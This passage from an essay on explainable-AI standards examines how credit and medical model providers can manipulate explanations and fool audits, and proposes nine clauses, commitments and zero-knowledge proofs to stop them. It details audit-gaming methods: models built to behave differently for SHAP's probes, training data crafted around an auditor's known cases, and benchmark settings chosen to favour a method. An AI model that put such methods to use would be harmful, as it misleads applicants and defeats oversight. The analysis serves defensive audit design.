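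There is strong evidence that a provider can choose a convenient explanation. With a common type of model, every person in the German credit data had more than 100 different counterfactuals. The choice of model adds further freedom. When two models gave a person the same decision, typically fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for the other. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. A provider could therefore choose between similarly accurate models based on the explanations they allow.

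The second claim goes too far. Once someone has fixed the candidates and chosen the fewest changes as the criterion, e1 is correct and e3 is wrong, and the full-access audits show that an examiner can sometimes prove this. Bordt and colleagues are right that nothing in the model determines which criterion to use, but someone other than the provider can choose one in advance.

The third claim is convincing for an audit of discrimination. An examiner can compare approval rates, or change the recorded gender in a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. Direct tests would also help with the loan table. On its own, e1 shows only that being a man *and* earning €3,000 more would have been enough. To learn whether gender mattered, the examiner would have to add the €3,000 without changing the applicant's gender.

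Explanations might still save an auditor work. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases remained difficult. The paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work, so its results don't show that explanations from a dishonest provider would help.

Testing the model directly also misses anything that happens after the decision. The employer who gives older applicants useless advice may have a fair model. To discover the unequal treatment, an examiner has to compare the explanations that different groups received.

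Most importantly, applicants usually can't query the model, so their alternative to a selected explanation is often no explanation. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant that £8,000 more income would have led to approval. The applicant can use this even if the lender chose it to avoid mentioning something else, provided that the model and the applicant's other circumstances stay the same. The explanation is far less useful for contesting the decision, because the lender may have left out the fact that would support a complaint. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a provider's explanation as proof that a decision was fair, but it doesn't show that the explanation is worthless as advice.

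### Evidence from deployed systems

There is much better evidence that providers could mislead people in this way than that they do. Goethals and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical. Hinns and colleagues, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, acted as the dishonest provider themselves, using public datasets. None of these studies documents a company that deliberately selected a misleading explanation for real customers.

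The interviews by Krishna and colleagues come closest to everyday practice. They show that data scientists who explain models to customers and managers often have several conflicting explanations to choose from, and the separate survey suggests that few have a principled way to choose. These findings are evidence that data scientists have the opportunity to deceive people by choosing a convenient explanation, but not that they do so.

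In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a customer received a favourable account of her credit standing that didn't match the refusal. This obvious mismatch doesn't show that anyone chose the explanation to mislead her. A well-chosen misleading explanation would fit the decision, so the person who received it would have no reason to ask what the provider had left out.

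## What a standard would need to specify

Almost every attack described so far uses something that the provider, or someone with the provider's access, can choose or change without the recipient noticing. A standard can remove that choice or require the provider to record it before seeing the results. The expression E(A(T), x, D, s) works as a checklist, because someone can interfere with the training data T, the case x, the reference data D or the settings s. The reported outputs and the tests also need rules. The laws and technical documents compared earlier do not specify most of these rules.

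### Nine clauses

In the last column of the table, "proposed" means that a published work recommends the clause, and "partly" means that a published work recommends some of it. "Inferred" means that the clause follows from the published attacks rather than from a published recommendation.

| Clause | Failure it blocks | How an auditor checks it | What it cannot stop | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
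| 1. Purpose and recipient | Advice sent to someone who needs grounds for a complaint | Compare letters with the declared purpose | A provider that declares whichever purpose suits it | Proposed |
| 2. Quantity explained | Shares of a score that people take for advice | Recalculate the quantity for sample cases | Recipients who misread a correct statement | Proposed |
| 3. Record of the training data and every change | Poisoning or deletion after the record begins | Compare random records with the original files | False records that entered earlier with matching paperwork | Partly |
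| 4. Reference data fixed by rule or drawn by the auditor | Convenient reference groups | Redraw the rows from the full pool | A distorted pool | Inferred |
| 5. Proof that the explained model and outputs are the deployed ones | Model swaps and altered scores | Rerun logged decisions or verify a cryptographic proof | A deployed model built to produce harmless explanations | Proposed |
| 6. Method, settings, seeds and tie-breaking declared in advance | Reruns, and criteria chosen after the results | Repeat the declared run | Experiments before the declaration | Proposed |
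| 7. Stress tests with a stated size of change and a pass mark | Explanations that a tiny change can overturn | Run the tests on fresh cases | Larger or different changes, and stable falsehoods | Partly |
| 8. Audit access to model, data and code | Audits based on the explanations alone | List what the auditor received | Material that the provider never recorded | Partly |
| 9. Retesting after retraining | Certificates for models no longer in use | Match the version in each letter to the tested version | Changes in the applicants between tests | Inferred |

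Clauses 1 and 2 use the terms that Leue and colleagues attach to every explanation. A lender could specify refused applicants as the target group, the score as the thing explained, and letting people contest the decision as the goal. Their definition also allows one system to explain another. If a lender buys separate explanation software, clause 5 would require the lender to show that the software explains the model that made the decision.

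Clause 6 comes mainly from Hinns and colleagues, who want providers to disclose all settings, seeds and computing budgets. They prefer a budget stated in search steps rather than minutes, since a faster computer would search further in the same time. If a method involves chance, the provider should use seeds set beforehand or combine results from several seeds. They also treat frequent ties between candidates as a sign that the ranking criterion is too coarse.

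A stress test needs to specify how much the inputs may change and how often the explanation must stay the same. A requirement to be "robust to small changes" is too vague for any explanation to fail. A testable version would require the main reason to stay the same for 99% of 1,000 applicants when their income and debt each change by up to £100. The earlier model with a ripple would probably fail this test if the lender explained it with gradients. The standard also needs a faithfulness test, since a stable explanation can be false and an unstable one can be faithful.

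### A lender from data freeze to refusal letter

Suppose the first toy lender has to follow all nine clauses. It scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income and adding three points for each year in their job, and it explains the scores with the marginal version of SHAP.

The lender freezes a file of 50,000 past loans, publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, and logs every later change with a reason. An auditor picks 200 records at random and compares them with the original loan files and repayment records. If 2% of the records are false, the chance of picking none of them is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. If only 50 records (0.1%) are false, the chance is 82%. The auditor would probably catch an attack on everyone's cost of recourse but miss one aimed at a few people.

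The lender trains the model and declares that it will explain each applicant's score by comparing the applicant with 1,000 people drawn at random from everyone who applied in the past year, whether or not they got a loan. The lender must freeze the list of applicants before the draw. Then the lender and the auditor each contribute a random number, and the sum determines who is drawn.

The size of the sample matters, as well as who draws it. Laberge and colleagues consider a company that keeps drawing genuinely random samples and sends the most convenient one. They point out that the company would need an enormous number of draws to reduce a share much, because the averages of random samples stay close to the true average. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of £15,000, the average of 100 random applicants typically misses the true £40,000 by about £1,500. The average would have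 to miss by £10,000 to bring the refused applicant's income share from −10 to zero.

Close rankings are much easier to change. This applicant's shares are −4 for debt and −6 for time in the job. If the standard deviation is £5,000 for debt and three years for time in the job, and the two are independent, a sample of 100 rows reverses the order of the shares about 7% of the time. A lender that could redraw the sample would need about 15 attempts to reverse the order. With 1,000 rows, the order would reverse in about one draw in a million.

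*Testing.* Once the lender can no longer change the model, the auditor draws new applicants, recalculates their shares and runs the stress test. The calculations are easy for a linear formula. For a neural network, SHAP software normally gives only estimates, so the auditor needs something to compare them with. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes an algorithm that calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's exact SHAP values. It handles far larger problems than earlier exact methods, but the paper calls it a first step.

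*Decision.* The refused applicant scores 12, as before. The lender stores the application, score, explanation and model version so that the auditor can rerun the case.

The lender writes in its letter that the applicant scored 12 and needed 20, and that last year's applicants averaged 32. Of the 20 points between the applicant and that average, income accounts for 10, time in the job for 6 and debt for 4. The lender adds that these figures are a comparison and don't show what to change. It then lists the three changes, to income, debt and time in the job, that would each have led to approval on its own. Sending all three means the lender can't choose which one the applicant sees. Goethals and colleagues cite work by Bove and colleagues that mentions the benefit of giving loan applicants several explanations.

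The lender can no longer swap in a low-income reference group, rerun SHAP until income drops out, or send the auditor altered scores without a good chance of being caught. But several manipulations would still succeed:

- *False records before the freeze.* An employee, or a company that sells credit data to the lender, adds records that raise the approval bar from 20 to 23. The letter then correctly says that the applicant needs £11,000 more income, and every later check confirms it.
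- *A convenient model.* The lender trains 50 models of similar accuracy and declares the one whose explanations it likes best. A log of every training run, with a rule for choosing among the results, would make this harder.
- *Substitute features.* The lender leaves gender out but keeps features that reveal it. The letter lists those features, and their shares are correct.
- *A model built for the audit.* With something more flexible than the toy formula, the lender can make the model treat SHAP's artificial applicants differently from real ones. Testing decisions about real applicants wouldn't expose this, although the detectors described earlier might.
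- *False applications.* An applicant who invents £8,000 of income gets a correct explanation of a fictitious case.

### What commitments and proofs establish

The fingerprint that the lender publishes is a cryptographic *commitment*. To commit to a message m, such as a file of loans or a set of weights, the lender combines it with a random number ρ and publishes the result:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

Cryptographers call a commitment *hiding* because it keeps m secret, and *binding* because m can't be replaced later. Hiding requires the random number, because without it a competitor could guess that the weights are 1, −2 and 3, compute the code for that guess and see whether it matched. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that providers publish commitments to information such as their training data. A regulator could later ask a provider to open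 the commitment by revealing m and ρ, then check that they produce the published code.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove something about m without opening the commitment. Here the public statement might be "the committed weights give this applicant a score of 12 and these SHAP shares", with the weights as the secret. Such a proof has three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the applicant's software accepts the proof.
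- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- *Zero knowledge*: the proof reveals nothing else about the secret.

The explanation may still reveal the secret formula. Anyone who knows the reference averages can recover the toy lender's whole formula by dividing each share by the applicant's distance from the average. The weights are −10 / −10 = 1 for income, −4 / 2 = −2 for debt and −6 / −2 = 3 for years. Yadav and colleagues therefore promise only that their proofs reveal no more about a model than its predictions and explanations already do.

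Their system, ExpProof, is the one described earlier that prevents a lender from switching models or choosing a favourable seed for LIME. Simply repeating LIME inside a proof would be very slow, so Yadav and colleagues use the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. LIME has to find the small linear model that best fits 300 altered copies of the application. In ExpProof, the lender finds it in the ordinary way and then proves that it is nearly the best. If l(w) is the error of the lender's solution w, and b is a number that the error provably cannot go below, then

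distance from the best possible error ≤ l(w) − b

A small right-hand side shows that the lender solved the problem accurately, and the proof has to cover only this subtraction and the numbers in it. Proof software works with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the model's weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%.

They tested two versions of LIME on networks with two layers of 16 units each. Standard LIME has a problem with applicants far from the decision boundary, because all the altered copies may get the same decision and leave nothing to explain. BorderLIME first searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. On average, for comparable settings, they cost:

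| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

An applicant's phone could easily handle a file of that size. But the lender in the example uses SHAP, and ExpProof covers only LIME, so someone would first have to build a similar system for SHAP. The networks tested were also tiny, so the results are weak evidence of the computing resources a model with millions of weights would need.

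Yadav and colleagues point to a different tool, a proof of training, to rule out a model trained to give harmless-looking explanations. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting for tabular data. It proves that a committed model is exactly what the standard training procedure produces from a committed dataset, so a lender could not secretly adjust the trees afterwards or add a penalty for embarrassing explanations.

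For about 30,000 credit card customers and 100 trees, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower connection, and the two sides exchanged 61 GB of data. The accuracy of the XGBoost version adapted for the proof was within 1% of ordinary XGBoost's. This seems practical for a lender that retrains a few times a year. However, whoever checks the proof has to take part in the exchange, so the method suits a regulator much better than thousands of applicants.

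### Why a valid proof doesn't make the data honest

A proof of training shows that the model came from the committed data, but not that the data describe real people. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit this in audits where it knows the test cases before it commits to a model.

Suppose the auditor's file includes someone with an income of £40,000 whom an accurate model should approve. The dishonest provider puts this person in the training data with the correct answer, then adds near-copies with incomes of £39,999 and £40,001 and labels them "refuse". It does the same for every feature and every person in the file. A decision tree trained on this data learns the right answers for the auditor's cases and refuses almost everyone else. The provider follows the training procedure correctly, so it can produce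 valid proofs of both the training and the tree's accuracy on the auditor's cases.

In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new cases from the same population. In a variation, the model passed a discrimination audit by approving men and women at nearly the same rate, but in use it decided almost entirely by sex. Comparing the training data with the auditor's data didn't reliably help, because the researchers could add extra copies of the auditor's cases to make the averages similar enough to pass a standard statistical test.

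They examined nine published certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. The proofs in those systems are mathematically sound, but they certify a model's behaviour on one particular dataset. The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh cases and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model passes on those cases.

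This gives a guarantee about people outside the test. Suppose the standard allows an error rate of t, and the auditor accepts a model whose error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck. The chance of accepting a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 2 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. If the standard allows 5% errors, the auditor accepts up to 7% in the test and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. The auditor can't reuse the cases once the provider has seen them, so every retest needs new ones.

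The guarantee assumes that the auditor can draw cases from the real population with correct answers attached. This is difficult in lending, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and it can take years to learn whether an approved one will. If the auditor takes the answers from the lender's own database, any false records there will also affect the test. Tests of explanations avoid this problem, because the auditor can check whether SHAP shares are correct or stable using new applications, without knowing their eventual outcomes.

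For the training data, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a digital key. The provider would then prove that every record carries a different person's signature. This would prevent the provider from duplicating or inventing records, unless it could also invent people with keys. A signature wouldn't show that the record was true. The paper leaves an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

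### Secrecy, cost and unlike fields

Providers will object that so much detail exposes trade secrets. They have a point, since the toy lender's letter shows that a few SHAP shares can reveal a simple model completely. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications and found that explanations can also help attackers extract private data or trick a model into wrong predictions. Most attacks on the explanations themselves require knowing the model's structure, its weights and the explanation method.

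These are reasons to limit who receives the full specification, but not to leave it unwritten. The applicant needs to know the purpose, the quantity explained, the reference group and the version of the model. The auditor needs the full specification, under a duty of confidentiality. Secrecy does not protect the applicant from the lender, which already knows all the details that Pachl and colleagues list. Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce what the auditor has to see, but a lender that publishes a readable formula does not need most of these measures.

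Computing time is a stronger objection to requiring cryptographic proofs than to the other clauses. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 refusals a day would keep one server busy for 19.5 hours. An auditor could instead rerun 200 randomly chosen decisions. If 2% of the explanations don't match the declared procedure, the auditor has a 98% chance of finding at least one mismatch, by the same arithmetic as for the loan records. Applicants would have to trust the auditor, which they wouldn't with proofs. For most lenders, sampling audits seem better, with proofs reserved for providers that refuse to let anyone inspect their models.

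Small lenders would struggle with even that. Many of the clauses could apply once to the company that supplies a scoring system, instead of to every lender that uses it. Each lender would still need its own reference data and log of decisions, because applicants differ between lenders.

Lending, medicine and policing may also have too little in common for one rule. Leue and colleagues write that there is not yet a universally applicable definition and guide for building explainable systems. Hinns and colleagues recommend standards for each field, which would set the ranking criterion, the changes that count as feasible, the permitted types of model and method, and the form of reporting.

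All fields can use the same nine clauses, with each field setting its own values. For loans, the stress test might change income by £100. For a heat map of a scan, it might change the brightness of each pixel by a few levels out of 255, and the clause on reference data would often be empty. The pass mark should depend on how people use the result. Pachl and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a CT image so that the diagnosis stays the same but the explanation highlights a different region. A radiologist might then take a biopsy from the wrong place. A test for this use should measure how far the highlighted region moves, a measure that doesn't apply to a loan refusal letter.

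A field that sets its own pass marks can set them too low, especially if providers dominate the committee that chooses them. Publishing the evidence for each pass mark would at least let outsiders see how many existing systems fall below it.

### Quality scores that depend on their settings

A pass mark requires a score, and the score also depends on the test's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) studies a common version of the removal test for faithfulness. The tester removes pixels in the order the explanation ranks them, starting with the highest, and records the model's confidence in its original answer along the way. If the explanation is good, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve counts as better.

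The tester has to decide how many pixels to remove at a time, what to put in their place, and whether to rescale the explanation first. Wickstrøm and colleagues took three block sizes, three replacements and two rescaling options from common practice, giving 18 combinations. On images of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with blurred ones instead of random noise moved layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from last to first among three methods.

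They then searched for settings that would favour each method in turn. On small chest X-rays, every method could win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient heat map | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient heat map | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Lower is better, and bold marks the best score in each row. Some margins are small, but a provider that has to report only the winner needn't mention them. The model, images and explanation methods are the same throughout, so an auditor who repeated the reported test would get the same result.

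As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks:

mean resilience rank = average of (position / number of methods)

where the best method in a comparison has position 0. Across all four of their image collections, LRP scored 0.29, SHAP 0.31 and the gradient heat map 0.41. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between the first two means very little. The averages can still correct a misleading impression. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gradient heat map had the best score under the starting settings and under all three sets of manipulated ones, but it came last on average rank. It must have done badly under many of the settings that those comparisons left out.

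Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that running every combination takes a lot of computation, and that someone still has to decide which settings to include. A provider that controlled this choice could add settings that suit its method. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, so a provider could improve its method's rank by including weak ones.

Ranking methods is also not enough for a standard, because the best of three bad methods still ranks first. A pass mark has to be an absolute score under stated settings. If those settings are public and never change, providers will tune their explanations to them, much as Luck and colleagues tuned a model to a known test file. To prevent this, a standards body could publish a list of acceptable settings and draw from it at random after the provider has committed to its method.
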